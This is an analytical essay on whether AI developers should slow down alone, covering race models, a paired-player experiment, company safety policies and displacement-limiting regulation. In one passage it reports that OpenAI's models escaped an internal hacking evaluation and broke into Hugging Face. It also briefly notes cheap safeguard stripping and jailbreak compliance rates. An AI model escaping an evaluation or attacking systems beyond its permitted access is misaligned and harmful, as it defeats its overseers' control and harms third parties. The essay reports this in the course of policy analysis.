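Most restrictions meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would slow development as well as require precautions, so in newer models developers choose how fast to go. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread across more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect to be worse off for it. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at that critical number. A policy that takes resources away from a rival could therefore make the rival's AI either safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are racing.

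Gan (2026) models the effect of restraint by a single laboratory in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Slower development usually lowers the total risk because it leaves more time for safety research. But a laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

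Each laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough risk. If the three laboratories decided together, they would accept a month that cut cumulative hazard (a running total of the danger) by at least 0.25 points. A laboratory racing alone requires a cut of 8.3 points. It adds 0.5 points because it ignores the harm to the other two, and 7.5 because it might lose the prize by delaying. Racing laboratories therefore use 50% of their computing power on capabilities, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would use 0.06%, take 69 months and have about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

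The table shows what happens if only one laboratory slows down.

| Restrained laboratory's share | Rivals' share in response | Risk with one laboratory restrained | Risk if the rule bound all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, one laboratory's restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. It still lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, partly because the rivals slow down in response. If they had stayed at 50%, the same formula would give a risk of 61%, so their response adds about four points to the benefit. In the terms used for carbon leakage, this is a helpful spillover.

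Rivals don't always slow down when one laboratory does. With three laboratories, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the ratio at exactly three, so small steps by one laboratory have no effect on the others, but larger ones do. With a smaller prize, the others would speed up and offset part of the benefit of restraint.

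The number of competitors also affects the risk. Two laboratories would race at 11% with a 53% risk, and four would race at the maximum of 95% with an 81% risk. This assumes that each laboratory's danger shrinks as more laboratories compete. If each laboratory's danger stayed the same, the total risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculated, though each laboratory might race less hard.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, and Gan adjusted the strength of commercial competition until the laboratories raced at the assumed speed. The model can therefore show how these factors interact but not how strong the race really is. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The model also treats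 all three laboratories as equally dangerous at any given speed, so it leaves out the main reason to worry about displacement, which is that some developers are less careful.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two firms could restrain each other without any rule. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, but without a danger shared by all the racers. In this model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete stop to its maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, after which both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

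If the danger is low, the only stable outcome is that both firms race. If it is high, racing is not stable, but pacing is, meaning that both firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. In between, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose profits would grow 10% a year faster if both firms raced than if both stood still, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing then gives up half of that extra growth, so it is worthwhile only if getting ahead of safety knowledge would bring a disaster risk of more than 5% a year. Faster safety research lowers this threshold.

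In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, and the leader waits if it is too far past the equilibrium's limit. The follower's speed adds no danger while it is behind, because the risk depends only on the most advanced firm. Restraint here therefore includes the catching up that critics of unilateral restraint fear most. But the follower has to stop once it draws level, and it does so only because it fears the same disaster. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals usually increases the risk. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to each other, while firms in the pacing equilibrium watch each other and can retaliate.

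Fear of disaster may not be enough to make governments hold back. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging the potential for catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that such great uncertainty should make them wait. Tan attributes their behavior to a race in which each side fears that the other will win.

### An experiment with paired players

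In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to act as companies racing in pairs to develop AI. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2.

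Unsafe choices raised the winner's chance of a setback, which wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. A winner who always chose unsafe faced the maximum chance, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who chose unsafe half the time faced half of that. The table gives the expected earnings, in experimental money, of players who made the same choice throughout an average race of nine rounds.

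| Maximum setback risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

At 60% and 90%, two players who both stayed safe would have earned the most, and neither could have gained by choosing unsafe throughout. Yet players chose unsafe more than half the time. One explanation is that a player who stays safe against an unsafe rival earns almost nothing (fourth column), so anyone who expects the other player to choose unsafe does better by choosing unsafe too.

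Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a 90% maximum risk behaved no more safely than those facing 60%, and a separate test of how much players liked gambling did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people in the first groups behaved. They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions made from the second round on, and found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one.

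The paper's title gives more weight to falling behind than the evidence supports. In the most detailed analysis, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third when both players had just chosen safe. When a player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the estimate was reversed, and leaders were more likely to choose unsafe again. The effect of being behind was not statistically significant in a version of the analysis that left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler version, leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe. The title may still be right, but its claim needs a new experiment designed to test it.

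The stronger finding, that players tend to copy each other, bears on displacement more directly. If it holds for companies, a careful developer makes its rival a little more careful, and one who cuts corners makes its rival more likely to do the same. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the association does not prove that one move caused the next. Each player also risked only their own small bonus, had only one rival, and could see exactly what that rival had done, whereas a company usually cannot see whether a competitor skipped a safety test.

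### Assumptions that make restraint backfire

The assumption of a single winner contributes most to a reversal, because it fixes the displacement rate at 1. It fits a case in which the first developer of a superhuman system gains lasting control or destroys everyone, but it fits cyberattacks and other misuse poorly, since an attacker can use any of many available models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this literature, notes that most race models assume the winner takes everything, whereas advanced AI may support several solutions side by side. The heavy use of both Chinese and American models on OpenRouter is consistent with several solutions coexisting, but it is evidence about today's products, not about a decisive future system.

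The result also depends on assuming fixed safety levels. In the worked example, the careless developer stays at 70% whatever happens. But it might become more careful after gaining the lead, because it felt less pressed or because customers and regulators watched it more closely. It would need to reach 80% to cancel the added risk from a restriction that cut the careful developer's chance of winning to 50%. The careful developer might also abandon some precautions to win back the lead, and if its safety fell from 95% to 90%, the risk would rise from 17.5% to 20%.

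In the 2013 model, every gain in safety slows the developer down. A long test before release does this, but research that makes a model follow instructions reliably slows the developer less, since it also helps to sell the model. If the careful developer in the example could raise its safety to 99% without losing any of its lead, the risk would fall from 12.5% to 9.7%. The case for unilateral restraint is therefore strongest for precautions that take little time and weakest for long pauses.

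Most of these models also treat a rival's progress as independent of the leader's. If followers learn from the leader, for example by distillation, slowing the leader also slows them, so the leader keeps more of its advantage. In the example, a restriction that raised safety to 99% but cut the careful developer's chance of winning only to 65%, rather than 60%, would lower the risk to about 11.2%. Gan examined the extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its capability research immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so each slows to the pace that a common rule would set. Real publication is slower and incomplete, and Gan's calculation leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings without slowing down.

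Finally, the models assume that the other side is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that an American rush to get there first could provoke it to race. The paper has no formal model, but the worked example can illustrate its argument. If the careless developer starts with a 10% chance of winning because it is barely trying, the risk is 7.5%. If the careful developer's haste draws it into the race and raises its chance to 30%, the risk rises to 12.5%, even though the careful developer is as safe as before.

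## The argument over slowing down alone

Developers who explain why they will not slow down alone usually say that less careful competitors would carry on, leaving the world no safer and perhaps less safe. They seldom cite race models. Opponents of an AI pause made the argument about competitors in detail in 2023. By 2026, leading American developers had written versions of it into their safety policies, while also asking governments to slow all of them down together.

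### From the pause debate to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Opponents argued that advocates wanted a pause that would cover every country and end gradually, but that governments would probably adopt one that covered only some Western countries and ended when politics dictated.

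Critics of a partial pause predicted that it would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. Companies would secretly train models on foreign hardware, and the researchers least worried about safety would join foreign laboratories. Governments outside the pause would try to attract investors while they had the chance. As those countries caught up, pressure to end the pause would grow, so it would probably end abruptly.

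Two other objections to a pause would apply even if no AI development moved abroad. Safety researchers learn by testing ideas on real models, and a pause would have left them with nothing stronger than GPT-4. Chips would also keep improving, so developers could train far stronger models as soon as the pause ended. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold during a ten-year pause.

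The forecast about researchers looks too strong given the stem cell case, in which few scientists chose to leave. The chip objection depends heavily on the length of the pause, because at the same rate of improvement, a dollar would buy about 32% more computing power after one year and 3% more after six weeks.

The premise behind the objection about learning counted against a pause in 2023 but now supports slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), agreed that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and that spending an extra year or two on that work could greatly reduce the risk.

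In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself and to pace frontier development generally. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly proposes that laboratories act collectively, with government backing. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

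The current argument is narrower than the one from 2023. Many people who now make it think slowing down would be good and object only to doing it alone.

### What the company policies say

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, limited the release of dangerous models and made no exception based on what rivals did. The second version, from April 2025, is stricter in some ways. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and also during development if the capability is "Critical".

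The second version also introduced the exception that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

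Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, concluded that the whole document "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. That gap became urgent on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for hacking, still under the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the exception may change.

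In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework to make its commitments conditional. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This condition is broader than OpenAI's exception because it can apply before a rival releases anything dangerous.

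Anthropic changed its policy the most. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, published in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, since its own models would then add little risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to regulate.

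The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. *Time* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps the appendix of commitments related to competitors that the third version introduced.

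In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. The argument about competitors leaves out the revision's damage to trust. If a promise lapses when competition gets tough, rivals have less reason to make their own, and joint restraint becomes harder.

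The claim about who sets the pace is also doubtful. In his November essay, Amodei acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a pause by the leader would slow its followers too. The worry about safety research is more convincing, because a company that stops releasing models loses the revenue that pays its researchers. But it could keep studying its existing models, which Amodei considers extremely informative.

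### Using up a lead

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of restraint a developer can practise alone. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead by spending the time on safety without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it. The argument against unilateral restraint applies mostly to dropping out, because burning a lead doesn't let a careless rival get ahead. However, a developer can do this only until its lead runs out.

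Anthropic appears to be using up its lead with its latest delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company has postponed pre-training, the first large stage of building its next model, until at least January 2027. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) put the delay at six weeks and reported that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

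Six weeks is about a third of the shortest lag in hacking ability that the UK AI Security Institute measured between closed and open-weight models, and a fifth of the longest. If those figures are a fair guide, Anthropic can delay that long without open-weight developers overtaking it. OpenAI and Google are much closer and could gain customers, but a customer who moves to one of them probably poses about the same risk as before. The delay is also too short to be much evidence about the effects of a year-long pause.

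The delay weakens the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible. According to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), investors took the news calmly and Anthropic's shares rose. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards. Each company acted alone, even though its official policy at the time treated rivals' behaviour as a reason to relax its own precautions.

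### Stag hunts and self-fulfilling predictions

People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

In his example, two countries could build superintelligence. If country A builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise A leads the world. If B builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise B leads. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and A ends up somewhere between leading and being led.

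Suppose A values a world it leads at 1, extinction at 0 and a world led by B at v. It values the world after a joint slowdown at (1 + v)/2, halfway between a world it leads and one B leads. If B holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to A and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, so A does better to hold back when v is above about 0.11. If B rushes, A does better to rush too, because holding back is worth only 0.4v. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable when v is above that threshold.

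The result depends on how much the extra time improves safety. The table shows how low the risk has to be after a joint slowdown for A to prefer holding back if B also holds back.

| Value A places on a world led by B (v) | Risk after a joint slowdown must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |

Someone who thinks a rival's victory is nearly as bad as extinction should race even against an opponent who holds back, unless slowing down makes AI very safe. Much of the disagreement over unilateral restraint may stem from different views of how bad a rival's victory would be.

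A also has to guess what B will do. If v is 0.5 and each side has an even chance of winning when both rush, holding back is better for A only if it thinks B is at least 46% likely to do the same. A small change in that estimate can reverse A's decision. If B reasons the same way, each side's pessimism can lead it to rush, which confirms the other's pessimism. Carlsmith warns that writing off cooperation can be self-fulfilling for this reason.

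He also notes that the stag hunt fails when a country does not believe in the danger, because that country has no reason to wait. If B thinks that rushing carries a 5% risk and a joint slowdown a 1% risk, it will hold back only if it values a world led by A more than 92% as much as a world it leads itself. Talking about cooperation won't persuade such a rival to wait, but evidence about the danger might.

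The legal scholar Gilad Abiri extends the point about self-fulfilling predictions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that governments remove safety rules because each fears the others will gain an advantage, which leaves all of them less safe. He also thinks they overstate the benefits. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up safety for a lead may keep the lead only briefly. This is a good reply to the claim that deregulation secures lasting dominance. It is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to slow down alone, because a short-lived lead leaves little time to slow down before rivals catch up.

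### The reply that nobody is asking for a unilateral pause

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, answers the displacement objection by pointing out that it wants an international treaty. This is a sound defence of the goal, because if the treaty covered every country able to train frontier models, the work could not move anywhere less careful.

It leaves open what a country or company should do before a treaty exists. A national campaign can win a national law long before diplomats agree on a treaty, and the opponents of 2023 were worried about that. Campaigners could address this concern by asking for a law that takes effect only when other named countries pass similar ones.

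Some opponents also reject a global pause, because they fear that an authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. PauseAI's reply does not address this objection. Carlsmith shares the concern about concentrated power but still wants governments to have the option of slowing down. He has tried to estimate how much a slowdown would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile, even if everyone complied. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at around 0.1%. Since safe superintelligence might prevent both, he thinks delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. A country slowing down alone would need a larger gain in its own safety to achieve the same net reduction, because its rivals would offset some of that gain.

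### When every developer is the careful one

Anthropic's policy refers to "responsible developers" but gives no test for who qualifies, so any company can count itself as one. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a way to give small security teams the tools that Anthropic had withheld, and a Chinese official could make Amodei's argument about authoritarian states against America instead.

Every developer except the least careful can truthfully say that someone less careful is in the race. This makes the argument hard to refute and nearly useless as a guide to who should continue. A common reply is that at most one developer can be the most careful, so the rest must be wrong, but a developer can make the claim correctly without being the most careful.

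A developer needs to ask who would take over its work. Suppose five developers cause 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of harm per unit of activity. If one withdraws, 80% of its activity moves to the other four in equal shares.

| Developer that withdraws | Its own harm | Average harm elsewhere | Relative risk | Displacement rate × relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| B | 2 | 3.25 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
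| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | 4 | 2.75 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| E | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Four of the five developers have a less careful competitor, but only A and B would increase harm by stopping alone. C or D would reduce harm by stopping, even though less careful developers would pick up part of its work. If all five stopped together, the harm would disappear, so even A has reason to want a common rule.

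Developers are also poor judges of how careful they are compared with their rivals. OpenAI's investigation found that its own models broke into Hugging Face in July. They had escaped from an internal hacking evaluation in which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. Few people would have expected OpenAI to be the careless developer whose AI attacked another company.

Commercial interest makes self-assessment even less reliable. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but did not think the industry should police itself. Self-interest would explain some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Expensive audits could keep small competitors out, but a limit on the speed of frontier development would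 constrain the leading company first and give its competitors time to catch up.

### Making the argument checkable

A developer that sincerely believes a rival's carelessness justifies its own looser rules could say so in a form that outsiders can test.

A company that relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival's release could name the rival's model and the evaluation that revealed the problem. OpenAI's exception partly achieves this by requiring public acknowledgement, while Google DeepMind's 2025 wording did not require any particular event. These details matter because a company could cite GLM-5.3 as a high-risk release without comparable protection. That might justify relaxing the rules for tasks GLM-5.3 can already do, but not for the more dangerous abilities that only Astra or Mythos 5 has.

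A stated margin of safety over competitors would limit how far a company could relax its rules. On CAISI's 2025 jailbreaking test, an American company could go from answering 8% of malicious requests to answering 90% and still be "more protective" than DeepSeek, which answered 94%. OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, should rule this out, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself. A promise to stay at least five times as strict on a named test would be easier to check.

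The exception also needs to be temporary. A company could promise to restore the stricter rule once the rival improved its safeguards, but that would not work if the rival had released an open-weight model, since copies would stay in circulation. In that case, the company could apply the exception to one generation of its own models and start again from the stricter rule with the next. None of the exceptions in the three companies' policies has come with such a promise.

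In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Such a promise tests a company's claim that it races only because its rivals are careless, since a company with that motive should be willing to give way to a more careful rival. The company would have to say in advance how it would recognise such a rival, and the Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements.

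Outsiders would still need to check whether a company was as careful as it claimed. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, without waiting for competitors, and in November he said the work had begun. This kind of unilateral step slows a company only a little and makes a later joint agreement easier to verify. Reaching that agreement may be harder. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree on a common way of pacing, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took employees through three proposals.

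Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company could use it to specify which rivals would lead it to speed up again, and by what measure.

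## Rules designed to limit displacement

A company that slows down alone can't control who takes over the work it gives up, but governments have some influence over that. They can lower the displacement rate by leaving users and developers with no less strict alternative. They can also lower the relative risk by making the likely substitutes safer, or try to delay the date when a dangerous capability reaches everyone. Several of the proposals below improve one of these quantities and worsen another.

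### Rules that bind every seller

A government that regulates only the developers on its own soil gives them a reason to move and foreign competitors an advantage. It can avoid both effects by regulating whatever companies supply to its market, wherever they are based. The EU AI Act works this way, and it treats offering a model as a free download as supplying it. The Act exempts free, open-source models from some paperwork unless it classes them as posing systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

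Three American states have passed laws covering the largest developers. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

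The duties depend on where a developer's customers are, as the EU's do, so a developer would gain little by moving its laboratory to Texas. They also cost little. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. The early years of Europe's carbon market suggest that rules this light should displace very little AI development, but they also don't block any releases.

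The thresholds in these rules leave gaps. New York's duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a developer that gives its weights away may never earn that much, however many people use its models. Alibaba would pass the revenue test on its other businesses, but a start-up such as Moonshot AI may not. Computation thresholds can also miss developers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and developers catching up usually need less computation than the leader did. Lawmakers chose these thresholds to exempt small companies, but they may also exempt the developers most likely to gain displaced users.

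Fines also work only on companies with something to lose in the jurisdiction, and DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy. A government could go further by banning the model and ordering Hugging Face to remove the files, but anyone who already had a copy could pass it on under another name. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's report, models that people download once, adapt, rename and build into other products are much harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

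A rule for hosting companies would probably cover more use than a ban on model files. Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 rent access from a host, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. A government could require hosts to do this for every model they run, which would lower the relative risk for casual misuse. The rule would not cover small models that run on a laptop, attackers with their own hardware, or hosts in countries without such a rule.

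### Duties on companies that deploy models

A government can regulate a bank that builds a product on an AI model even if it can't regulate the model's developer in Hangzhou. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require businesses that use high-risk systems to follow the supplier's instructions, assign a person to oversee the system, and keep its logs. These duties are the same whether the underlying model comes from Anthropic or DeepSeek, so a company can't avoid them by switching models.

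The United States has nothing as general, but the House committees' twelve recommendations include a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials, according to Smalley. The bill of materials would list the models inside a product, so programmers who bought Cursor's Composer 2 could have seen that it contained Kimi. Suppliers can list only the models they know about, though, and a company that built on a renamed derivative might not know which model it came from.

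In Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule that applies only to the company adapting an AI system can lead the system's supplier to cut its own safety work. But a developer whose models refuse as little as DeepSeek's did in 2025 has little safety work to cut.

Duties like filling in a bill of materials reduce accidents in ordinary business use, such as hijacked agents and leaked records. Criminals don't comply, so these duties have little effect on deliberate misuse.

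### Limits on Chinese models in government work

The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An earlier, narrower bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries unless Congress and the White House budget office approved, MeriTalk reported. A rule for contractors would also cover thousands of private companies.

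American experience with telecoms equipment is discouraging. A House committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, yet small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Inspectors can find physical equipment such as a radio on a tower, yet even after that, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* that Chinese telecom firms had kept footholds in American networks.

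A limit on contractors would lower the displacement rate, since a contractor whom Claude refused could no longer turn to GLM-5.2. But some of the refused work is defensive. If such a rule had bound Hugging Face in July, the ban and the filters on American models would together have left its staff with no capable model to analyse the attack. The limit therefore needs a way for defenders to get quick access to an American model.

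It also sorts developers by nationality instead of by tested safeguards. Contractors could still use xAI's models but not those of Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute graded higher than xAI.

### Vetted access in place of a full ban

A government or company that considers a model dangerous can offer it to vetted users instead of withdrawing it from everyone. The Commerce Department switched from withdrawal to vetted access in June, when it let more than 100 organisations back onto Mythos 5 after two weeks.

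Vetting, which people usually defend as a way to reduce displacement, does keep ordinary customers with the careful developer. But it hardly changes the displacement rate among attackers, because the check blocks them just as a ban would. The gain comes from defenders, who keep a tool that a ban would have taken from them, and from revenue that doesn't go to rivals.

Vetting takes time that defenders may not have. OpenAI acted quickly for a large company, but it admitted Hugging Face only after Hugging Face's staff had finished analysing the attack. Organisations can avoid this delay by applying before they need the model, but a small hospital is unlikely to think of doing so. Criminals can also steal or buy a vetted account, which becomes more likely as a company admits more organisations.

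### Safer open-weight alternatives

Some people want to make the likely substitutes safer by helping American companies build open-weight models. In early September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times saw the bill as a sign of "deep-seated anxiety in Washington".

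The most detailed plan is Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), which makes three proposals. First, the government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met performance and safety criteria, and would pay only on delivery. Donors used a similar advance market commitment to get pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. Second, agencies that need to customise and host their own models would prefer secure American open-weight models to closed ones, building on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. Third, the leading closed laboratories would consider selling American open-weight developers the right to distil their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour normally protects companies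 from legal liability if they meet set conditions.

How much these plans would lower the relative risk depends on the harm. The House chairmen put the cost of stripping a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing, so a determined attacker would get about as much help from an American model as from an equally capable Chinese one. The plans are more promising against agent hijacking, which DeepSeek's models resisted poorly, because a company has no reason to remove a protection that keeps its own agents from obeying strangers. Hedlin hopes American researchers will also learn to remove dangerous abilities altogether. That seems more realistic for knowledge about pathogens than for hacking skills, since GLM-5.3 got much better at exploiting software flaws even though Z.ai wasn't aiming for that.

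A subsidised alternative also spreads capability. Suppose people do 300 units of risky activity on Chinese open-weight models, where each unit does three times as much harm as it would on a closed service. If all 300 units move to a safer American model, where each does only twice as much harm as on a closed service, total harm falls from 900 to 600. But if the American model is free and good enough to attract another 150 units that would not otherwise have happened, total harm returns to 900.

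Timing is a harder problem. Lambert and Brand found that people who use open models tend to pick the best one, so an American alternative has to match the leading Chinese models to win their users. If it is much better, everyone gets the more advanced capabilities sooner. Selling distillation rights would make this more likely, because it would transfer the best closed models' abilities directly into downloadable weights. The government could limit funding to models that match the best open-weight model at ordinary work but are no better at hacking or biology, though developers might find the hacking condition hard to meet.

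None of this binds a careless developer. DeepSeek or Moonshot would lose some users and could carry on publishing as before.

### Staged release and shared testing

A developer that intends to publish weights can first give the model to defenders, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. This delays general access and gives defenders time to make repairs. Two weeks is short compared with the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview. But a developer that waits longer risks losing users to whoever publishes first, so a long period of early access probably needs an agreement among the main open-weight developers.

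China may restrict access to its own models before anyone negotiates an agreement to do so. The House chairmen wrote that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models, and that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, argued that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Such restrictions would lower the displacement rate for those models without any American rule.

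Shared testing lets customers and governments compare developers on the same tasks. The British and American institutes' joint work on Kimi K3 is the best example so far. But testers who have to wait for the public weights can only assess a model after anyone can download it. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. Earlier testing needs the developer's cooperation, which is possible in China, since DeepSeek hired Concordia AI to assess one of its models. A developer would be much more reluctant to send an unreleased model to a rival government, and the arrangement would not cover developers that refused.

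### Action against distillation

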